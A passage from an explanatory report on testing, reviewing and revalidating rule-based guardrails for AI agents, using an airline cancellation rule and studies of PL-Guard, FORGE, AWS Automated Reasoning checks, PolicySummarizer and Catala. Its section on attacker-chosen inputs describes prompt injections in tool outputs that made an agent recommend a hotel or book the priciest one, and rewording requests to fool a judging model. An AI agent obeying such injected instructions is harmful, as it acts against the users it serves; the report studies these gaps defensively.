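A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the model's scores are wrong. In one example, the user asked about obtaining another person's official record. The model scored "the request is harmful" at 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" at 0.107, so the rule's probability was 0.006 and PL-Guard kept the reply. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding terms for other people's records and the user's authorisation. They also say that the reply, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, was arguably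 safe, although the benchmark labelled it harmful. The scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the model is right nine times out of ten.

When the constraint is a trained classifier, such as one of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the whole constraint works like one of these terms. It has no separate conditions to isolate, so testers have to evaluate it on a sample of cases.

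### How many tests are enough

Suppose a constraint gives the wrong answer in a fraction p of cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the standard formula for repeated independent tests, in which the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that n tests all pass falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/n. If all n tests pass, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

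| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row matches a FORGE translation that earned a perfect reward. Its 18% limit is optimistic because the 15 conversations repeated only three tasks. The second row matches a model given the policy in its prompt. That model answered none of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. PL-Guard failed on one of 200, which gives a limit of about 2.4%, so the test doesn't establish whether PL-Guard or the policy in the prompt is safer.

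If one test fails, the airline needs about 47,000 tests with no other failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If it repairs the rule after the failure, it has to start again with fresh cases, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. For the same reason, if a pipeline revises a rule until it passes a set of tests, those tests can't count as a run without failures.

Exact rules are quick to test. FORGE made about 24,000 decisions per second when Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded calls, so it could process 30,000 in under two seconds. PL-Guard took about 30 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, so 30,000 prompts would take ten and a half days.

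Finding the expected answers usually takes longer. Butler and Finelli note that somebody has to determine whether each output is correct. At one minute per case, 30,000 cases would take a person 500 hours. A judging model would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of correct decisions, people would have about 300 false alarms to investigate. It might also miss the failures the test was meant to find.

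The sample must also contain enough of the relevant cases. If 1 in 100 of the agent's calls is forbidden, 30,000 ordinary calls include only about 300 forbidden ones. If the guardrail stops all 300, the test shows that it wrongly allows fewer than about 1% of forbidden calls, which is a much weaker result than showing that it allows fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Random cases and chosen cases therefore have different uses. Suppose the case 0010, an insured customer with an uncovered reason and no other ground for cancelling, makes up 1 in 10,000 calls. The airline would need about 30,000 random calls for a 95% chance of including it, whereas every MC/DC suite for the correct rule contains it. But the airline can't tell from five passed chosen cases how often the guardrail will fail in use.

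### Where sampling reaches its limits

For the most critical systems, testing would take too long to demonstrate the required reliability. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft computer whose chance of failure must be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 of them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

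Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can run tests quickly. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, the same target would need 1.3 years of testing. A guardrail for cancellations is closer to this kind of system than to a flight computer. If the airline can tolerate one wrong decision in 10,000, it will have enough computing time to test for that error rate.

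A more serious problem for the airline is that the tests may not resemble real use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive. They add that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody could yet convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

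The rule with the moved bracket might look reliable if the airline tested it on calls from a quiet month, when few customers had both a cancelled flight and a reason outside their insurance. If a strike then grounded hundreds of flights and the insurance excluded strikes, the guardrail would wrongly refuse all the affected customers who had to cancel through the agent. The earlier test result would no longer apply, even though the rule had not changed.

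Finding and repairing faults also becomes slower. Common faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones occur rarely and fixing each one improves reliability only a little. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command-and-control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. An airline that corrected its rules whenever a customer complained would probably see a similar pattern, with mistakes in rare exceptions remaining longest.

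### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Sampling assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as the tests, but an attacker looks for cases that fail. If a judging model wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 randomly worded messages, an attacker who sends 30,000 such messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. The attacker can improve those odds by learning from each refusal, and may be able to reuse a successful message indefinitely.

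Average success rates can hide such weak points. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and other tool outputs contain malicious instructions. With their strongest set of defences, attacks succeeded in 10 of 4,745 runs, or 0.2%. All ten aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. FORGE checked tool calls but not replies, so it could not stop them, and an attacker who knew this would choose that goal.

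Some failures in the same experiment came from a missing rule. In three runs without one of the other defences, the malicious instruction was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user had requested. The user had set a maximum price, but no rule checked it, so FORGE allowed the bookings.

Deliberate attacks are therefore useful tests, because each success reveals a fault that random cases might never reach. A failed attack doesn't show what a more skilled attacker could do. How much this limitation matters depends on which facts the attacker can influence. A solver can check how the rule combines B, F, I and C in all sixteen cases, and a customer who wants an undeserved refund can't change the booking time in the airline's database. But the customer can keep rewording the reason for cancelling until the model that evaluates C accepts it.

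## Human review, records and revalidation after change

Every check described so far leaves some decisions to a person, such as which reading of a clause is right or what answer a test should expect. The quality of those decisions depends partly on the information people are given. The decisions also go out of date when the policy or the software changes.

### The verifiable synthesis paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) argue in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that language models can't remove the need for review. If an administrator supplies a complete and unambiguous specification, ordinary software can compile it, so a language model is unnecessary. If the specification is ambiguous, the model's interpretation can't be checked against anything definite. They call this the verifiable synthesis paradox.

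Despite the paradox, a person who couldn't write a complete specification may still be able to recognise a wrong result. The owner of the cancellation policy may never have thought about customers who booked an hour ago and whose reason for cancelling isn't covered, but can probably say at once whether they may cancel. To recognise a wrong result, the reviewer needs an accurate account of what the rule does.

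A language model's clear explanation of a rule is weak evidence that the model has understood it. In one study, researchers had models explain 587 AWS access policies in English, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Most of the reasoning models rebuilt an equivalent policy 86–94% of the time, but the lowest figure was 36%. When the researchers gave the reasoning models a policy and asked whether it allowed particular requests, half of which it did, the models were right only 59–68% of the time. The models tested included Grok 3, and newer ones would probably do better.

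### Computing an exact summary

PolicySummarizer, the researchers' tool, derives its description from the policy itself. In one example, a musician's policy allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to all files except the songs and lyrics of one album. The tool works in five steps:

1. Software turns the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. From the formula it builds a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. This one accepts only the permitted requests.
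3. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, which is a pattern describing the permitted file names. The musician's pattern has over 4,000 characters.
4. A language model shortens the pattern, in this case to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`.
5. Software counts the strings that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If the result is below a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the long, exact pattern instead.

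A score of 1 means the two patterns match the same strings up to a fixed length (100 characters for AWS policies). The model's short pattern scored 1 for 497 of 546 AWS policies. For 27 others, it had almost no overlap with the exact pattern, so without the last step a reviewer would have read a description of the wrong files.

A threshold below 1 is risky because every string counts equally, so a summary could leave out one confidential file and still score almost 1. The researchers recommend requiring a score of 1 for high-assurance reviews. Their summaries also cover only which resources a policy gives access to, not who may use them or under what conditions. The airline's cancellation rule consists entirely of conditions, so its truth table would be a more useful exact summary.

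### Reviewing a change with and without the tool

The researchers asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to review access policies, first as raw code and then with PolicySummarizer.

| Question | Correct with raw code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Which resources does the policy allow? | 25 (61.0%) | 41 (100%) |
| Give one allowed path outside the reports folder | 29 (70.7%) | 35 (85.4%) |
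| Which paths did the change add? | 18 (43.9%) | 39 (95.1%) |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 16 (39.0%) | 38 (92.7%) |

For the last two questions, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer to both was "none". Many of those who read the raw code reported changes that didn't exist.

Everyone saw the raw code first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers estimated that practice alone would have raised the last score from 16 to about 28, well short of 38. A more important limitation is that the change task contained no harmful difference to find. Participants also had to work out what a policy allowed rather than check whether it matched a written document. The study supports giving reviewers computed summaries, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a mistranslation.

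### Linking each rule to its source

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the service that compares three translations of a chatbot's answer, gives reviewers a fidelity report. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the report breaks the source document into numbered statements of one fact each. It links every rule and variable to the statements that support it, with a written justification and an accuracy score for each. It also gives two overall scores from 0 to 1, one for coverage, which estimates how much of the document the rules represent, and one for accuracy, which estimates how closely they match its intent.

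The links make it easier to find a rule without a supporting statement, which may be an invention, and a statement without a rule, which may be an omission. The moved bracket, (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C, would be harder to spot because the rule would link to the right sentence and use all the right facts. The overall score might not reveal the error. If the score were a simple average over 50 rules, one completely wrong rule would lower a perfect score only to 0.98.

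### Repairs that a person approves

In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced that the service can propose clearer descriptions for variables that its translation models interpret differently. It can also propose rule changes that make failing tests pass.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains the second workflow. The customer supplies the current rules, at least one test, the source document and, if they wish, written instructions. The service tries a change, runs the saved tests, and adjusts the change if they still fail. It then shows the customer the proposed changes beside each test's old and new results, and applies the changes only if the customer accepts them.

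An example in the same article shows how much that decision can matter. Under a company's rules, anyone employed for at least six months qualifies for parental leave, and a test fails because part-time employees should not qualify. The service's proposed fix deletes the six-month rule and adds one excluding part-time employees. All four tests now pass, and the walkthrough tells the customer to accept the change.

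But the six-month requirement is gone. Unless another rule grants eligibility, the policy can no longer confirm that a full-time employee with eight months' service qualifies. Keeping both rules would have created a contradiction for part-time employees with long service. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends resolving such conflicts by merging the rules, which here would give "full-time employees with at least six months' service qualify". The four tests would have given the same results whether the rules were merged or one was deleted.

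The article advises customers to "trust Test results over the diff", although in this example only the list of changes showed the loss. It also warns that editing a rule to make tests pass can make it less faithful to the source, and recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after a repair.

### Tests and repairs from one system

The service can also write the tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes generating questions and answers from the source document. AWS's *StartAutomatedReasoningPolicyBuildWorkflow* lists extraction, test scenarios, fidelity reports and repairs as workflows of the same service. If related models do all this work, one misreading could affect the rule, the test's expected answer, the repair and the accuracy score. These may then agree with each other despite the error, and the person who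 approves the repair may be the only independent check.

An airline could restore some independence by having the policy's owner write a few tests from the policy text and keep them outside the service, where the repair process can't use them. For the cancellation rule, one test could describe a customer who booked an hour ago and whose reason for cancelling isn't covered.

### Lawyers and programmers working together

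The Catala project relies far more on human judgment for the translation. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language for legislation, in *Catala*. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and write the code for each passage beside its text. The language lets them state a rule and then its exceptions, as many statutes do.

The researchers designed this process after studying how French administrations program benefits and taxes. Usually, lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. Staff at one administration told the researchers that the specifications were often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. When a lawyer and a programmer work side by side, they don't need the specification, and the lawyer can answer questions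 as they arise.

The team encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which 27 articles of law and several executive orders define. Their program gave the same results as the official online simulator on the cases they compared. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its published source code to check that case. They found that the code was missing an exception and wrongly applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories. The simulator's developers corrected the code after the team reported the error.

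*Rules, Computation and Politics* examines how French housing benefits are calculated. The researchers couldn't see the official program, so they rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the officials who write the rules. They found that programmers had made unnoticed choices, including simplifications of the law, and that errors in the published legal texts were a normal part of the administration's work.

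Merigoux also found that the housing rules conflict when a tenant rents a single bedroom and shares it with roommates. The responsible administrations considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so it remained unclear which rule applied. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a test generator for Catala programs, reports that the tool later found the same conflict automatically, though it could not resolve it either. The tool runs the program on one case, then uses a solver to find another case that takes a different path through the code. For the full rental rules, it produced 186,390 cases in under seven hours.

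CUTECat also found all 20 errors that its developers planted, in 0.55 seconds each on average. Those errors made the program give no answer or two conflicting ones, which software can recognise without knowing the law. A wrong amount looks like any other answer, so a lawyer has to calculate the correct one. To make this easier, the tool uses round numbers where it can, such as an income of $11,000 instead of $10,000.01. But rounding can move a test away from the boundary, where confusion between "below" and "at most" would show.

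Pair programming is slow. Encoding about 15% of one difficult section of the US tax code took four two-hour sessions. For a short policy that controls refunds, a few such sessions would be reasonable.

### Approving too readily

Even readers with legal training can approve wrong code. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students Catala code for part of the US tax code, after a short introduction to the project and the statute. They had secretly changed one comparison from "at most" to "at least". After ten minutes of reading and fifteen minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of the seven had spotted the error.

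The researchers found this encouraging, since the students had never programmed before and were new to US tax law. An organisation that relied on the students' approval would still have installed a wrong rule in five cases out of seven.

The students were overconfident about code that people had written. Reviewers of a machine's proposals may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough independent checking. Neither the Catala experiment nor the PolicySummarizer study measured this bias. In the PolicySummarizer study, participants' average confidence in reviewing the change rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5 with the tool. Their accuracy also rose, so the added confidence was justified, but the researchers didn't test whether participants would notice a wrong summary.

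The airline can reduce the risk by having the policy's owner decide sample cases before seeing the proposed rule. It can also measure the risk by occasionally adding a rule it knows is faulty to the review queue. If a reviewer catches all of 20 such rules, the airline can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 14% of similar faults. Reviewers who know that some proposals are deliberately wrong may also read more carefully.

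### What a change invalidates

An approval applies to a particular policy text, rule, set of data fields and enforcement engine. Suppose an update to the airline's booking system makes the time-of-booking field record the latest change to the booking instead. A customer with a month-old booking could then change seats and cancel within 24 hours as if the booking were new. The rule would be unchanged, so comparing formulas would not reveal the problem.

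When the translator model is replaced, evidence about an installed rule still holds if somebody checked that rule directly, but the old model's error rate is weak evidence of how accurate the new model's translations will be. A new enforcement engine requires evidence that it applies the existing rules correctly. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how Amazon replaced such an engine. Engineers reconstructed a formal specification, proved a new implementation correct and generated production code from it. Even after the proof, they validated that code under deployment conditions.

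Versioning prevents some accidental changes. In Amazon's service, a guardrail can use either a numbered version of the rules, which nobody can edit, or the working draft. A guardrail attached to the draft would start using a repair as soon as somebody accepted it.

### Comparing, replaying and running without enforcement

Suppose the airline amends its policy so that customers may also cancel if their flight is more than three hours late (D). The new rule should be

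B ∨ F ∨ D ∨ (I ∧ C).

A solver can compare this with the old rule in both directions, much as it compares any two Cedar policies. It finds no case that the old rule allows and the new one refuses. The newly allowed cases are

D ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬(I ∧ C),

which are customers with a long delay and no other ground for cancelling. Before the translation, the policy's owner can write down the change they expect and later compare it with this result.

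If the translator moved the bracket while adding D, it would produce (B ∨ F ∨ D ∨ I) ∧ C. The solver would report that, of the 32 possible cases, the new rule refuses 12 that the old one allowed. The amendment only adds a permission, so any new refusal is an error. This check is stronger than most because the old rule provides a formal reference, but it won't reveal a condition missing from both rules. The solver can also run out of time, as PolicySummarizer's did on 26 of 546 pairs. A cautious reviewer would give such a pair a full review.

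The solver shows which decisions can change but not how often they will. To estimate that, the airline can replay logged calls through the old and new rules and list the decisions that differ. The log has to contain the facts as they were at the time of each call, because a booking record changes after a cancellation. Replay may also underestimate the effect of a new permission, since customers who knew the old rule may never have asked to cancel a delayed flight.

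The airline can then run the new rule on live calls without enforcing it, while still enforcing the old one. This can expose faults in current data, such as a delay recorded in minutes when the rule is written for hours. It doesn't show how the agent would respond to the new rule's refusals, because the agent never receives them. The airline could learn this by first enforcing the new rule for a small share of customers.

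### A release record for the cancellation rule

A release record lists what the airline approved and the evidence for it. The record below covers the amended rule and uses invented figures. The last column lists the changes that would make each entry out of date.

| Entry | Content | Out of date if this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Cancellation policy, version 8, clause 3, with a checksum of the file | The policy text |
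| Approved reading | "Covered reason" applies only to insured customers; a delay of exactly three hours doesn't count. Approved by the head of customer policy | The clause, or the owner's interpretation |
| Rule | B ∨ F ∨ D ∨ (I ∧ C), release 4 | The rule |
| Facts | B and I from the booking record, F and D from flight operations, C from a judging model | A field's meaning, a tool's schema or the judging model |
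| Translator | Model version, prompt and settings | The translator, for future rules only |
| Owner's tests | All 32 combinations, answered from the text before the owner saw the rule, plus delays of 180 and 181 minutes; all passed | The approved reading or the rule |
| Comparison with release 3 | No new refusals; new permissions only for long delays, as the owner expected | Either rule |
| Replay | 8,200 calls from 90 days; 140 changed from refused to allowed, none the other way | The rule or the source of a fact |
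| Run without enforcement | 14 days, 1,300 calls; 22 differences from the old rule, all due to long delays | The rule, the source of a fact or the engine |
| Engine | Version number and test results | The engine |
| Known gap | The judging model was wrong about C in 11 of 400 messages | The judging model or the mix of customers' messages |
| Fallback | Release 3, with staff handling cancellations for long delays | The policy text or the data fields |

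If the booking system changes the meaning of its time field, the record's entries for the facts, the replay and the run without enforcement go out of date. The approved reading, the owner's tests and the solver's comparison still hold, so the airline can correct the field and repeat only the affected checks. If a customer complains about a refusal, staff can use the record to find out whether the approved reading, the rule, a false fact or the engine caused it.
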